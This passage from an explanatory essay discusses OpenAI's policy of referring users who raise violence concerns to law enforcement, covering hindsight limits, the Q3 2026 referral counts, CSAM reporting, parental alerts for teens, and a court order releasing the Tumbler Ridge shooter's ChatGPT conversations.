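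Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so reviewers could have applied a test of imminent danger correctly and still not referred her. The looser criteria fit this case better, but OpenAI already knew how the case ended when it wrote that it would refer the account under them. The effect on other users depends on how many harmless people meet the same criteria.

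The published figures are not enough to judge OpenAI's policy of referring cases to law enforcement. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that this figure has no baseline for comparison. Outsiders would also need to know how many cases reviewers considered and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

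Child sexual abuse material is easier to handle than possible violence because the file itself is the evidence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Referrals over possible violence depend on predictions about people, so they need more careful review and can't be made in anywhere near those numbers.

A company can also take steps between banning a user and calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether the teenager has access to a weapon, and a mistaken alert to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken police visit. Alerting family doesn't help if the family is part of the danger, or if the user is an adult living alone.

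A provider that keeps evidence for these decisions also has to expect that others will read it. On December 3, 2026, a US judge ordered the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT made public with only narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and a US statute that protects electronic communications, but the judge found it had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT. The case is unusual because the press had already published many of the conversations, but a provider still can't promise users that messages stored for safety reasons will stay private.
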